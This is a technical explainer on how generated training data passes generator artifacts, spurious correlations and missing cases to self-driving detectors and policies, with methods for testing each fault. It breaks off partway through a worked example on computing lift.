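# Generator artifacts and inherited blind spots in models trained on synthetic data

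## How generated data reaches a detector or a driving policy

Self-driving vehicles and mobile robots depend on models trained on large collections of sensor recordings. Recording and labelling this data is slow and expensive, and recording vehicles rarely capture the events that matter most for safety, such as a crash ahead or a child running into the road. Developers therefore increasingly add generated data, meaning images, video or other sensor data that come from a generative model (a generator) instead of a sensor. Many of these generators are world foundation models, which are large models trained first on general video and then adapted to driving or robotics.

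Generated data can help where recordings are scarce, but it can also pass the generator's faults to the model trained on it. An inherited blind spot is a kind of input on which a model fails because the generator of its training data omitted or distorted such inputs.

Most of the models that learn from generated data are detectors or policies. A detector turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class such as "car" or "person", a box marking its position, and a confidence score. A policy returns an action, usually the path the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. Some policies use a detector's list as input, while "end-to-end" policies turn camera pixels into driving commands with a single network. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a move from many small modules, such as one for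 pedestrians alone, to fewer, larger models. Waymo also keeps a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

### From a recorded drive to a condition video

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline from the chip maker NVIDIA. One sample scene that is easy to follow through the pipeline is a suburban street at night, with palm trees on both sides, parked cars on the right, a few oncoming cars and no pedestrians.

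The pipeline starts from structured labels, which are three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, people and other objects, together with lane lines, road boundaries, crosswalks, traffic lights and signs. The object boxes in NVIDIA's released data fall into twelve classes, from automobile to animal. The "person" class covers pedestrians of every age, and there is no class for wheelchairs. Software projects these shapes into the camera's view frame by frame to produce a condition video, a moving line drawing of the street that specifies where everything is but not what it looks like. For footage without labels, such as dashcam video from the internet, another model estimates the map and boxes from the pixels, so any object it fails to detect is missing before generation begins.

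A language model then rewrites the original clip's caption for seven settings: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. Its instructions are to change the weather or the time of day but keep the scene and the actions. The caption for the snowy version of the suburban street still has palm trees, now with snow on their fronds, and still has no pedestrians. Each new caption goes to the generator with the same condition video. From 5,843 recorded clips, cut into two segments each, NVIDIA made and released 81,802 generated videos.

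### How the generator turns noise into video

Most current generators of driving video use some form of latent diffusion, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced for still images. A latent diffusion model has two parts, which developers train separately.

The autoencoder is a pair of networks. Its encoder compresses an image *x* into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent *z*, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion model works only on latents. During training, a program takes the latent of a real image and mixes in random noise ε of a known strength *t*, which gives a noisy latent *z_t*. The network ε_θ has to estimate the noise, and training reduces the average squared error

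L = E ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y) ‖²

where *y* stands for the condition, such as a caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and lets the network remove a little of it at each step. When a clean latent remains, the decoder converts it to pixels. Newer systems often train the network to predict the direction from noise to data rather than the noise itself, but the stages are the same.

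Generators can compress video heavily. *GAIA-2*, by Russell, Hu and colleagues, describes Wayve's driving video generator, whose encoder reduces 24 frames, or about 31 million colour values, to about 81,000 numbers, a factor of 384. To generate video, the model produces this compressed form, called the latent, in fifty denoising steps, and the decoder has to supply the fine texture. Rombach and colleagues justify compression by arguing that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive. That argument is sound for pictures that people will look at, but weaker for images given to a detector, which may respond to detail that no person notices.

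Rombach and colleagues also point out that one autoencoder can serve many generators, and developers do share them. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a later generation of the NVIDIA models, describes a video encoder taken from a different generator, Wan2.2, and kept frozen during training. Generators with different names may therefore leave similar traces.

Developers steer the generator's output through conditioning. For text, an encoder turns the caption into a series of vectors, and "cross-attention" layers compute how much each vector should influence each position in the latent. The same mechanism accepts semantic maps or bounding boxes (described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). For the condition video, Ren and colleagues instead attach a second network branch that processes the line drawing and feeds its output into the generator, whose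 own weights they leave fixed. Both kinds of conditioning are learned from examples, and the examples have gaps. Russell and colleagues took the boxes for GAIA-2 from an object detector, so any road user the detector missed had no box in the generator's training data.

### From generated clip to training example

The generator has now produced a front-camera video of the suburban street in snow. Another model uses the first 57 frames to generate matching views from the vehicle's other cameras. Then a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, checks each clip for objects that vanish, distorted shapes, rendering glitches and similar faults. Its instructions allow minor imperfections. Ren and colleagues report that this filter discarded 3% of the clips. Such a filter removes only visible errors, so it would not reject a clip because it has no pedestrians.

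The surviving frames need no new annotation, because the boxes that went into the condition video become the labels. This assumes that the generator drew each car where its box was. An inserted object's position and size can differ from the request, so *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to locate the object as drawn and refit the box to it.

Their work also shows practice moving toward generating data based on a detector's failures. After each round of training, the system uses the 75 scenes where the detector does worst to choose what to generate next. The final detector gained about four points of mean average precision over a baseline that replayed the dataset, with roughly half as many generated frames. However, the system chose its targets from the same validation scenes used to score the detector, so some of that gain may reflect tuning to those scenes.

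The developer then trains the detector on a mix of generated and real frames. On the road, the detector receives only real images. If it misses a person, the planning software won't brake for that person unless another sensor or an independent check catches the omission.

### Reading the scores

The miss rate is the share of real objects that a detector fails to find. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real pedestrians, 950 by day and 50 on snowy nights, and the detector misses 38 of the daytime group and 20 of the night group. The overall miss rate is 5.8%, but it is 4% by day and 40% on snowy nights. A slice is a subset with a describable property, such as "pedestrians on snowy nights". Now suppose that generated training data cuts the daytime misses to 19 and raises the night misses to 25. The overall miss rate falls to 4.4%, while the rate for the snowy-night slice rises to 50%.

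Miss rate depends on how much confidence the developer requires before a detection counts, while average precision (AP) covers the whole range of confidence thresholds. If there are four pedestrians, a detector might return five boxes that are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in order from most to least confident. Precision at each correct box is the share of boxes so far that are right, which gives 1, 1 and 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth pedestrian, which adds a 0. The average of the four values is about 0.69, and a perfect detector would score 1. Benchmarks differ in how they interpolate precision and in how closely a box must match, so AP values from different benchmarks are not comparable. AP uses confidence only to rank the boxes, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether detections with a stated confidence of 90% are right nine times in ten.

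A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the real world. If the detector in the example missed 5% of pedestrians in generated snow and 40% in real snow, it might have learned a shortcut, or the generated snow might not have looked enough like real snow.

In Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, Ren and colleagues used a variant of AP that allows some error in an object's distance. Their camera-based detector scored 0.299 overall and 0.265 in fog when trained on 2,000 real clips. When each pass through the data included as many generated clips as real ones, those scores rose to 0.337 and 0.308. The gain was far smaller on Waymo's public dataset, where the score rose from 0.625 to 0.634 with one generated clip for every two real ones, and to only 0.627 with equal numbers. All these scores are for vehicles, so they don't show whether pedestrian detection improves. In a separate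 test with lidar, which measures distance by laser, the mean over three classes rose from 0.240 to 0.250 because gains for buses and trucks outweighed a drop for cars from 0.371 to 0.366.

The same group trained a policy to predict the path the recorded vehicle took. Its average error fell from 1.026 to 0.976 when they added three generated clips for each of 135,000 real ones. In scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, a targeted addition of about 2% cut the error from 0.774 to 0.692. These gains are useful, but they were measured on replayed recordings of real driving, where the policy's choices never change what happens next.

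### Policies that learn inside a generated world

A generator can also respond to a policy as the policy drives. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) finds that data generated in advance are mostly used for supervised training, in which every example comes with a correct answer. Data generated in response to the policy are more often used for reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, observes the consequences and receives a score.

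In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The Waymo model generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can steer it with driving actions, a scene layout or plain language. Sample scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a tropical street with palm trees under snow. Waymo says that simulating traffic that reacts to the vehicle helps it find rare events before they occur on the road and makes reinforcement learning possible. Google released a successor to Genie 3, Genie 4, in late October (Deutscher, 2026, *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*).

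Waymo argues that Genie 3's pretraining on a very large and varied set of videos lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". This is plausible for appearance, but the model's knowledge of those situations comes from the pretraining videos, which have gaps of their own. The claim is harder to support for lidar output. Waymo uses further training to transfer what the model learned from flat video into lidar, and the announcement shows sample scenes but gives no error rate against real lidar measurements of the objects in such situations.

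The generator and the policy can be the same network. *Cosmos 3* describes a single architecture that works as a video generator or, after further training, as a robot policy.

### Four ways a fault passes down the chain

A generator's decoder produces every pixel of a generated frame and can leave regularities, often invisible, that form a fingerprint. The risk is greatest where the fingerprint coincides with the label. For example, if a developer inserts generated pedestrians into otherwise real street images, a detector can score well in training by finding the fingerprint and ignoring the person. The developer can test for this by encoding and decoding real test images with the generator's autoencoder, changing nothing else, and checking whether the detector's scores change.

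The generator can also link one attribute to another. Russell and colleagues balanced their training data to preserve realistic combinations, such as certain weather and light in certain regions. A combination that is realistic in Britain may mislead a detector elsewhere. Caption rewriting weakens some of these links, since any street can now have snow, but leaves others in place. In the snowy version of the suburban street, the caption describes some cars as "driving cautiously", but in the condition video every car still moves as it did on the original night. A policy that learns from such clips is trained to treat paths from the original weather as correct for snow. This follows from the pipeline's design, but Ren and colleagues did not measure its effect. To find such links, a tester can change one attribute in the request and record what else changes in the output, then compare miss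 rates on real scenes where the usual combination is absent.

Some cases never appear in the generated data. GAIA-2 was trained only on driving data from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Ren and colleagues say a key limitation of driving generators is their dependence on the training distribution. The generators often struggle with accidents and extreme weather because recordings contain so few examples. Generating seven weather versions of a street without pedestrians does not add any pedestrians to the data. Testers can find the omissions they think to look for by counting what each slice of the generated data contains. To find the others, they need real test data collected independently of the generator, with miss rates for each slice.

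Finally, the generator can change the outcome of a scene. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on 100 dashcam recordings, all of which ended in a collision involving the recording vehicle. The researchers gave each world model the frame from half a second before impact and the vehicle's recorded path. The model Vista generated the collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. In the remaining scenes, the other road user swerved, changed speed or faded from view, the recording vehicle left its prescribed path, or the gap between the two stopped closing. A new model that the researchers trained on both accident videos and routine driving generated the collision in 86% of scenes. This model had an advantage because its training data included other clips from the same accident collection as the test recordings. It also generated more false collisions on uneventful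 footage from that collection, 8% compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

Checks of image quality will not catch this fault, because a generated near miss can look entirely realistic. Comparing generated endings with recorded ones, and then testing the decisions based on them, will reveal it. The same researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart and used two of the models, Vista and the new one, to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had begun to cross, Vista's predictions led to a choice to brake in only 30% of the decision frames, compared with all of them for the new model.

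## Testing whether a detector has learned the generator's texture

A detector can learn to use the generator's fingerprint as a shortcut when generated images are common for one kind of object and rare for the others. A tester has to measure the images to learn whether a fingerprint exists, and then test the detector to learn whether it responds to the fingerprint.

Most of the evidence on fingerprints comes from forensics, where researchers try to tell generated pictures from photographs. They also call their models detectors, so we call them "forensic classifiers" here to distinguish them from the object detectors on a vehicle.

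### Where the traces come from

Upsampling is the best-understood source of this texture. The decoder enlarges the latent by a fixed factor, often 4 or 8 in each direction. It repeats the same operations for every cell, which leaves a faint pattern that recurs every 4 or 8 pixels. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) compared three closely related latent diffusion models. The two with a factor of 4 left peaks in the frequency spectrum at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, and the one with a factor of 8 left peaks at multiples of 1/8.

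The decoder also loses something. Every photograph contains sensor noise, small random variations that have nothing to do with the scene. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why little of it survives. If training minimises squared error, the best image the decoder can produce from a latent *z* is the average of all the images that *z* could stand for. The variance of the original image *x* splits into two parts,

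Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

and the reconstruction keeps only the first. Noise that the latent does not record falls into the second. Since noise dominates the finest detail, the output has too little power at high frequencies. The argument assumes that the latent holds almost none of the noise, and real autoencoders train on other objectives besides squared error. Nebioglu and colleagues nevertheless measured the effect in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator.

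Photographs also share a typical spectrum, in which average power falls with spatial frequency *f* roughly as 1/f^α, with α close to 2, and is concentrated in horizontal and vertical directions. Corvi and colleagues found that generated images differ from real ones at middle and high frequencies, and that generators have particular difficulty with diagonal detail.

Finally, a generator can reproduce marks that were already in its training data. In the same study, diffusion models trained only on JPEG files compressed at quality 75 generated images containing JPEG's pattern of 8×8 blocks.

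### Measuring a fingerprint

A tester can start with about 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images of the same size and file history. Subtracting a denoised copy from each image removes most of the scene and leaves a residual r_i. The Fourier transform rewrites this residual as a sum of waves:

R_i(k, l) = Σ_m Σ_n r_i(m, n) · e^(−2πj(km/M + ln/N))

Here *M* and *N* are the image's dimensions in pixels, *k* and *l* count the cycles across the image in each direction, and *j* is the imaginary unit. The squared magnitude |R_i(k, l)|² is the power of one wave, and its average over all the images is the power spectrum S(k, l). The tester averages S over rings of equal frequency, f = √((k/M)² + (l/N)²), and plots the resulting curve for the real and the generated set. To compare the curves with the power law, the tester skips the denoising step and transforms the images themselves.

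The ring curve shows missing or surplus power at each scale, but it can hide an upsampling pattern because it averages an isolated peak with every other point on the ring, so the two-dimensional spectrum is worth inspecting too. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) describes a variant that brings out fixed patterns. The researchers averaged 1,000 residuals before taking the transform, which mostly cancelled random noise but kept anything that appeared in the same place in every image. They found strong peaks for the generators GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion.

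The ring curve alone can be enough to identify an edited image. Nebioglu and colleagues studied inpainted images, in which a generator had redrawn one masked region. A linear classifier given only the ring-averaged spectrum of the supposedly untouched background separated these images from the originals with an AUC of 0.941. (AUC is the chance that a random edited image scores above a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the researchers copied the original pixels back into the background, the AUC fell to exactly 0.500. About 12,000 of the 30,000 photographs in their benchmark are street scenes from the driving dataset Cityscapes.

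Blurring generated frames does not reliably remove the generator's fingerprint, because some of its traces are in the low frequencies, which a slight blur leaves largely intact. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) partly converted the latents of photographs to noise and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn the noise back into images, which gave near-identical copies. They then made hybrids that combined the low frequencies of one version with the high frequencies of the other. Forensic classifiers based on large pretrained vision models mostly classified the hybrids according to their low frequencies. Replacing only the lowest band of a copy, up to a cutoff of 0.05, with that of the photograph changed the verdict from generated to real. One of these classifiers also stayed accurate under moderate blurring,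 resizing and JPEG compression. The hybrid test covered only one generator and only copies that the classifiers had already recognised as generated.

### When the trace predicts the label

Suppose a developer has 100,000 street images, of which 1,000 show a wheelchair user. A generator made 900 of those 1,000, and all the other images are real.

Over the whole collection, the odds that an image shows a wheelchair user are 1,000 to 99,000, or 1 to 99. Among images without the fingerprint they are 100 to 99,000, or 1 to 990. A model that can recognise the fingerprint therefore lowers its training error by cutting the odds tenfold whenever the fingerprint is absent. By Bayes' rule, the multiplier is

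P(no fingerprint | wheelchair user) / P(no fingerprint | no wheelchair user) = 0.1 / 1

Images captured on the road never contain the fingerprint. If the shapes in a camera frame alone would justify even odds, the missing fingerprint lowers the model's odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. This is below most confidence thresholds, so the model usually reports nothing.

The developer had the same figure of 1 to 990 before adding any generated images. The 900 generated images were supposed to make wheelchair users less rare in training, but a model that sorts by fingerprint undoes this. It is also unlikely to learn much from those images about what a wheelchair looks like, because it can predict their label from the fingerprint alone.

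This arithmetic applies to a model that labels whole images and recognises the fingerprint perfectly. An object detector labels boxes, and in a fully generated frame the cars and buildings carry the same fingerprint as the wheelchair user. The detector therefore cannot use the fingerprint to place the box, though the fingerprint could still influence its choice between "wheelchair user" and "pedestrian". When a developer pastes a generated person into a real frame, the fingerprint also marks where the person is.

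Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove a more general result in *From Fake to Real*. If certain backgrounds go with certain classes in a dataset, and generated images differ statistically from real ones, then adding generated images cannot make the label independent of background and image source taken together. This is because the added images don't change the mix of backgrounds and classes among the real ones.

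The same researchers measured how mixing real and generated images during training affects accuracy, using pictures of dogs and birds in typical and unusual surroundings. With real images alone, accuracy on the worst combination of class and background was 30.6%. Adding generated images to balance the combinations raised it to 59.5%. Using the same number of generated images in a separate, earlier training stage raised it to 72.6%, which suggests that mixing the two sources had lost part of the benefit.

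*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the shortcut most directly. To balance a set of photographs by gender, the researchers used an inpainting model to replace men with generated women and women with generated men. Photographs of men were more common, by 2.3 to 1 in the test set, so most of the added people were women. The researchers then repainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each real test photograph, which left the true ratio of men to women unchanged.

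An image classifier trained on both the real and the added images predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the untouched photographs, but only 1.5 on the repainted ones. With a different network, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6. When every training image contained an inpainted person, so that the trace was equally common for men and women, the ratios barely changed (from 1.9 to 1.8 and from 2.1 to 2.0). The models learned to associate the trace with women only when it was more common in training images of women.

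A similar error can arise when generated data replaces old recordings. *Always Be Dreaming* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that learns new classes from real images while synthetic images stand in for the old ones. The trained network represented real images of the old classes as more similar to real images of the new classes than to synthetic images of their own class, so it tended to mistake old classes for new ones. Those synthetic images were much cruder than the output of current generators. Still, a developer who deletes old recordings for privacy reasons and keeps generated substitutes would have the same combination of real new data and synthetic old data.

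*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) addresses this risk in the detection of camouflaged vehicles. The researchers filter out edited images with visible faults, such as merged vehicles or deformed outlines, and compare detectors trained on the filtered and unfiltered sets. They also try refining the whole image with a second generator, so that the detector learns camouflage instead of the marks of editing. This may make the trace more even between a vehicle and its surroundings, but every edited image still carries a trace that the real images lack.

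### Newer generators, worse training data

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that images from newer models were less useful for training classifiers. For each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained a classifier on those images alone and tested it on real photographs. For five of the generators, they also trained an object detector. The results for these five appear below, along with scores on new images from the same generator.

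| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Accuracy on the generator's own images (%) | Detector AP on real photographs | Detector AP on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0 | – | 20.2 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 47.7 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 | 50.1 |
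| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 | 69.5 |

The decline is uneven. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, reached 30.5%, less than the later version 3.0. The right-hand columns show that the detector trained on Qwen-Image scored highest on its own generator's images and lowest on real ones, which matters for anyone who validates on generated data.

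To find out what had gone wrong, Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the training to test structure and texture separately. For structure, they converted every image to a depth map, which keeps shapes but removes colour and texture. For texture, they used a classifier that processes only 9×9-pixel patches and so cannot recognise an overall shape. The gap between the results of training on generated and real data was smaller with depth maps than with normal images, and larger with the patch classifier.

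They also filtered the images by frequency. In their methods section, the "high-pass" images keep frequencies up to 20% of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, and the "low-pass" images keep those above 80%. This is the reverse of what the terms usually mean, so the two cutoffs appear to be swapped. The results make sense with the usual meaning, because the gap was wider when the classifier saw only fine detail than when it saw only coarse detail. Anyone repeating the test should confirm the cutoffs in the code.

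To isolate the autoencoder's effect, the researchers passed the real training photographs through one of three autoencoders, with no diffusion step, then trained a model on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy on fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7%, depending on the autoencoder. Accuracy on coarse detail fell by less than two points, and accuracy on unfiltered images fell from 73.0% to about 70%. The autoencoder therefore damages fine texture badly but accounts for only a small part of the overall gap in the table.

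Much of the rest seems to come from a lack of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this with density and coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020. A pretrained network turns each image into a point, and each real image *i* gets a neighbourhood B_i that reaches as far as its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. For *N* real images and *M* generated images y_j,

density = (1 / kM) · Σ_j Σ_i 1[y_j is in B_i]

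coverage = (1 / N) · Σ_i 1[at least one y_j is in B_i]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 generated pedestrians all fall inside the neighbourhoods of the same ten out of 100 real ones. Coverage is 10%. With *k* = 5, density is 2, which is high, since each generated image counts once for every neighbourhood it falls in. A high density with a low coverage thus means that the images are individually realistic but crowd around a few typical cases, which is one way for rare varieties to disappear.

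Many of the generators that made poor training data showed this combination. Others, including SDXL, scored low on both measures, which suggests that their images lie away from the real ones altogether. Detailed captions that a language model wrote from the real photographs raised coverage and accuracy, especially for newer generators. They did little to improve texture, so better prompts would not remove a generator's fingerprint.

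These results transfer to driving only in part. The study covers 200 classes but no driving data. For the detector test, a segmentation model, SAM3, drew the boxes on both generated and real images, and even the detector trained on real photographs reached an AP of only 20.2. The study also generated its images from text alone and replaced all the real data with them. In Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, by contrast, the layout of each scene came from a recorded drive, and Ren and colleagues saw gains when they mixed generated clips with real ones.

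The split between structure and texture reappears in a study that mixed real and generated images. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) tests models that assign a type of land use to every pixel. When generated images made up half of the training mixture, the models improved on classes that depend on context but got worse on classes that depend on appearance or on connected shapes, such as rivers, even though the images scored respectably on a standard measure of realism. The comparison held the amount of training fixed, so it shows that the generated images were worse than the real ones they replaced. It does not show whether adding generated images to the real ones and training for longer would help.

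### Matching file formats first

File handling can leave patterns that resemble a generator's fingerprint. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, which leaves a pattern with the same period as the one left by a decoder that enlarges by a factor of 8. If the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, which add no such pattern, a model can separate them without using any trace of generation. Driving data can have this problem because recorded frames usually pass through the camera's own processing and a video codec, while generated frames are processed and saved differently.

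Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, measured how large the error can be. Their real photographs were in WebP and their generated images in JPEG. A forensic classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.9999. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score dropped to 0.7254.

They first tried to fix this by converting only the generated images before training. The new classifier scored 0.9976 on test images prepared in the same way, but it gave unconverted generated files a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated, because it had learned to recognise the conversion. Applying the same final encoding to both classes solved most of the problem and raised the score on unconverted files by 0.176. Some traces of earlier processing remained, since simple pixel statistics still separated the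 classes better than chance.

Checking file extensions does not reveal earlier compression. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) describes a collection of real photographs that its creators had compressed as WebP and then saved as PNG, a lossless format that preserved the compression marks. Forensic classifiers trained on it took WebP compression as a sign of a real image. One classifier also associated downsizing with real images, because its training procedure shrank the real images, which typically had higher resolutions. A tester should therefore crop, resize and encode both sets with the same software and settings. Re-encoding the real test images in several ways then shows how much encoding alone changes the object detector's scores.

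### The autoencoder round trip

The round-trip test compares the object detector's results on real, labelled test images before and after they pass through the generator's autoencoder. The tester saves both versions in the same way and compares miss rates, false detections and confidence for each slice at a fixed threshold. For a video generator, the test requires short recorded clips instead of single images.

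In the wheelchair example, a shortcut should make the detector report more wheelchair users after the round trip, including some in images that contain none, whereas damage to fine detail should lower detection across all classes. A second detector, trained only on real data, gives a baseline for that damage. Hirota and colleagues' results show why this baseline is needed. When they repainted body parts, the predictions of a model trained on no generated images shifted from 3.5 men per woman to 3.0.

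A detector whose score is unchanged after the autoencoder round trip may still have learned the generator's texture, because the autoencoder leaves only part of the trace. Nebioglu and colleagues attribute 97% of the spectral change in their backgrounds to the autoencoder and under 2% to the diffusion step, but the diffusion step had not altered those backgrounds. Cozzolino and colleagues used diffusion to rework whole images. One of their classifiers labelled 97.9% of real photographs as real, and 95.5% after an autoencoder round trip, but it flagged copies that the diffusion model had partly regenerated. It is therefore worth adding a version of the test in which the generator adds moderate noise to the latent and then removes it. In Cozzolino and colleagues' experiments, the copies stayed close to the originals up to about half of the full noise level, so the labels should usually still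 fit, though small or distant objects need checking.

The result also applies only to the autoencoder tested. Rajan and Lee found that a forensic classifier trained against an older autoencoder assigned stronger "real" features to reconstructions from the newer FLUX autoencoder. They suggest that the classifier had learned to treat fine detail, which the newer autoencoder can reproduce, as a sign of a real image. The round-trip test should therefore be repeated when the generator changes.

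### Swapping generated and real regions

Region swaps can show whether a detector responds to an object or to its surroundings, which a round trip cannot do because it changes the whole image. Nebioglu and colleagues combined real and generated regions of the same images and recorded how often one forensic classifier labeled the results as generated.

| Test image | Masked region | Background | Judged generated |
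|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Original pixels | Original pixels | 1% |
| Autoencoder round trip | Real content, decoded | Decoded | 91% |
| Real region restored | Original pixels | Decoded | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | Generated | Decoded | 89% |
| Real background restored | Generated | Original pixels | 11% |

The classifier relied on the decoded background and hardly at all on the generated content. The inpainted region still contained a usable trace, since the classifier was right about 75% of the time when it received only that region.

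For an object detector, the tester can build the same five versions of a street scene, with a person in the masked region, and compare the detector's confidence in that person. If confidence in a real person rises when only the background has been through the decoder, the detector is responding to a trace spread over the frame. To test for a trace on the person, the tester can paste a decoded copy of a real person back into the original photograph, keeping pose, clothing and position the same. If confidence rises much more than it does for the detector trained only on real data, that suggests a shortcut. Doing the same with an empty patch of road checks whether the trace alone can produce a detection. Small masks with softened edges help rule out the visible seam as the cause.

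This second kind of trace matters particularly when developers insert objects into recorded frames. Several common editing tools can restore the original background after inpainting. This makes the image look better and hides the edit from many forensic classifiers, but it also confines the fingerprint to the inserted object, inside the box the detector has to learn.

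## Checking which attributes the generator ties together

A generator can also link things that anyone can see in the picture, such as darkness and empty pavements. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines such a link as a label *y* and an attribute *a* for which

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

in the training data, so that knowing the attribute changes the chance of the label. The co-occurrence is spurious if the link is absent or much weaker where the detector will work. A trained model may rely on only some of the links in its data, so a tester needs to count the links and then run an experiment on the detector.

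### How unrequested links arise

A prompt for "an airplane" doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so the generator uses a default. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross et al., 2025) measured such defaults for 30 everyday objects. All the generators tested drew mostly passenger planes, although they could draw military ones on request. For one generator with known training images, the skew in its output had a correlation of 0.85 with the skew in those images. Flying birds were one exception. They were fairly common in the training images, but the generator rarely drew one unless asked, so adding examples to a generator's training data may not change its defaults.

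A developer who raises guidance, the setting that controls how closely the output follows the prompt, may get more accurate scenes but less variety in everything the prompt leaves out. When Teotia and colleagues raised it from 2.0 to 7.5, one generator's score for producing requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315, while its score for variety in unspecified attributes fell from 0.839 to 0.802.

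Training captions influence which things a generator can draw together. *DOS* (2025) measures how often two objects share captions by dividing the number of captions that name both by the number that name at least one. Objects that usually have different backgrounds shared captions significantly less often, and the study gives this as one reason for generators' failures to draw such pairs.

The layouts and captions given to driving generators are more detailed but still incomplete. In *M4World* (2026), the inputs describe each object in text but do not specify the buildings or trees behind the road, so the generator can fill them in with whatever usually accompanied similar inputs in training.

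### Dataset signatures in generated images

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested how much of a dataset's character remains in images generated by a model trained on it. They trained a classifier to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. It was correct for 82.0% of real images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection and repeated the test on the models' output, where accuracy was 77.6%.

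Some of that accuracy could come from colour or texture, since the average colour of a real image was enough to reach 48.5%. To isolate content, the researchers captioned each real image in one sentence and used the same generator to draw a new picture from each caption. A classifier still identified the original collection 58.1% of the time, and only the content of the captions could have distinguished the collections.

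Zeng and colleagues listed the objects in each real image and fitted a logistic regression to predict the image's collection from them, which was right about 52% of the time. Its coefficients linked traffic lights, for example, to the photo-sharing collection YFCC. None of the three collections is a driving dataset, but a tester could fit the same kind of regression to separate generated from real street images. Adding a term for each pair of objects would show which combinations the generator produces too often or too rarely.

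### Objects that change with demographic words

Generators can skew the ages and skin tones of the people they draw, or default to particular countries, but an audit of people alone would miss changes in the objects around them. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used five image generators to make pictures of cars, laptops and six other products, with prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". They made 20 images per prompt, 8,000 in all, and tagged them with a vision-language model.

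They compared groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they share no values. The divergence in car body type between men and women reached 1, with mostly sedans "for men" and compact cars or hatchbacks "for women".

In 852 cases (26.6% of the total), all 20 images had the same value for an attribute, such as rose gold for laptops "for women". The total counts each attribute separately and appears to include the plain prompts. Not every uniform case is a stereotype, because some attributes, such as whether the product carries text, are fairly trivial.

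Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by an average of 30.9% across three generators. But in two of them, the images within each group became more alike, though the change in uniformity across all three was not statistically significant. The study did not include driving generators or street scenes, but the same mechanism could affect a prompt for an elderly woman getting out of her car, since the words describing her might also determine which car appears.

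### Computing lift

The audit starts with a list of tags. *X-World* (2026), a report on a driving world model, describes about 100 tags covering weather, road surface, lane markings, road users and the vehicle's own behaviour. The tester runs the same tagger, with the same instructions and image size, on generated and real images. The tags must describe the generated images rather than the prompts, because the generator may not have followed the prompts.

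For each pair of tags, the tester then computes lift, the observed joint frequency divided by the frequency expected if the two were independent:

lift(a, b) = P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b))

A lift of 1 means no association. Take 10,000 generated images with these counts:

| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Day | 1,950 | 7,050 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

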